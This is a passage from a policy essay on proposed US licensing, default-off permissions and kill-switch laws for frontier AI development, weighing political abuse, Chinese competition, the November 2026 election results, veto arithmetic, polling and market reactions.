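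Political abuse is probably the critics' most serious concern. Londoño accuses the Food and Drug Administration of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons, and expects an AI agency to punish companies that the government dislikes. Anthropic evidently worries about this too, since its share filing warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The bargaining example shows how the abuse might work. A president who could let a license lapse could ask for something unrelated to safety, such as unrestricted military use of a model, and the developer would lose $900 million by refusing.

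Supporters answer that the government already has this leverage, without the limits a statute would impose. After the June order on Fable 5, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this kind of reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and predicted that the dispute would recur within weeks. Londoño himself thinks a formal agency would at least have to base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks. The Common Dreams piece, which supports licensing, argues that no administration should be able to use it to extract favors.

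This is a good reply to someone comparing licensing with the present arrangement. It is a weaker defense of expiry in particular, because an official can abuse an expiring license just by not acting on the renewal application, whereas abusing a halt power requires issuing an order. A statute could make this harder by giving renewals to a bipartisan board and requiring it to publish a reason within days of every lapse. Development would still stop, but a lapse with no credible reason would attract attention from Congress and the press.

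The last objection is that foreign developers would keep going. ITIF argues that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a halt would give China an advantage without removing the danger. This objection matters even to someone concerned only about a fast takeoff, since one that began in China would be no safer. American developers also argue that their domestic competitors would keep going if they stopped. A federal license would address this by binding all of them, which Anthropic says it wants.

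The longer a halt lasts, the more of their lead developers lose. If American developers were eight months ahead, a one-month lapse would erase an eighth of their lead and a year-long one would erase all of it. Supporters also point to ways of limiting a rival's progress. The Common Dreams piece argues that two governments could verify a treaty by watching each other's chip factories and large data centers. The United States could tighten its export controls in the meantime, though it has not been consistent about this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then.

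A treaty also looks distant. According to the Common Dreams piece, President Trump rejected cooperation on AI after meeting President Xi in September, arguing that the leading country should not share its work with the other. The two governments agreed only on a way to contact each other when an AI system causes trouble. Until there is a treaty, supporters of a default-off rule have to argue either that short halts are tolerable or that an uncontrolled takeoff would be so bad that it hardly matters which country causes it.

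### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Among the winners, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote the day after the election that the party's first priority should be a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Greg Casar agreed, according to MeriTalk. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

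Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). After the election he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

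Democrats also disagree with one another. National Law Review lists licensing among the points in dispute and describes proposals ranging from federal technical standards to bank-style charters for AI companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new AI. As described, neither plan would set an expiration date for permission.

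Voters seem more willing than Congress to halt AI development. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% said they should continue. In an October survey cited by National Law Review, 66% wanted more AI regulation. In the NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But many voters worry about data centers because of electricity bills, which a license for training would affect only indirectly. The polls also probably overstate support for a license that repeatedly stops work, since respondents did not have to weigh lost jobs, higher prices or a Chinese lead.

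Investors' reaction will make legislators more cautious. On November 5, although Congress had not passed anything, the Nasdaq index fell 5.52%, its biggest daily drop in 19 months, and an index of chip makers fell over 12%. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months on fears of AI regulations* attributes the fall to fears of tougher rules after the Democratic victory, and reports that S&P 500 companies lost $3 trillion in value.

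That doesn't mean the market had priced in licensing. Shares had risen the day before, when investors welcomed the end of the campaign. *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026) also mentions doubts about whether AI spending will pay off, and quotes an investor who expected very little legislation to pass for two years. Many of the winning candidates had campaigned against data centers, and that opposition was a more immediate threat to chip sales than any federal license. Still, a senator considering a 90-day license will remember the $3 trillion. If Anthropic's shares end up in ordinary pension funds, as the Common Dreams piece warns they might, more of the senator's voters will have money at stake in each renewal.

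The most likely way around a veto is a bill that the president can't easily refuse. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the analyst Ed Mills, who thinks Democrats could put AI rules into one of the bills Congress must pass every year. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, this makes the president's alternative worse, because a veto could close part of the government or hold up the defense budget. He could still veto the bill and blame Congress. Republicans whose votes the bill needed might also accept modest testing rules more readily than a license that stops development at the country's most valuable companies every time it expires.

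Laws that let officials order a halt have better prospects than default-off permissions. The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties. A Republican senator, John Kennedy, proposed a bill requiring developers to include a way to shut their systems down, but the Senate blocked it in September. Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. A serious accident might do that, but a law written in the weeks after one would probably give officials the power to stop that kind of accident. Lawmakers would have little time to work out license terms, renewal tests and what happens if officials don't respond.
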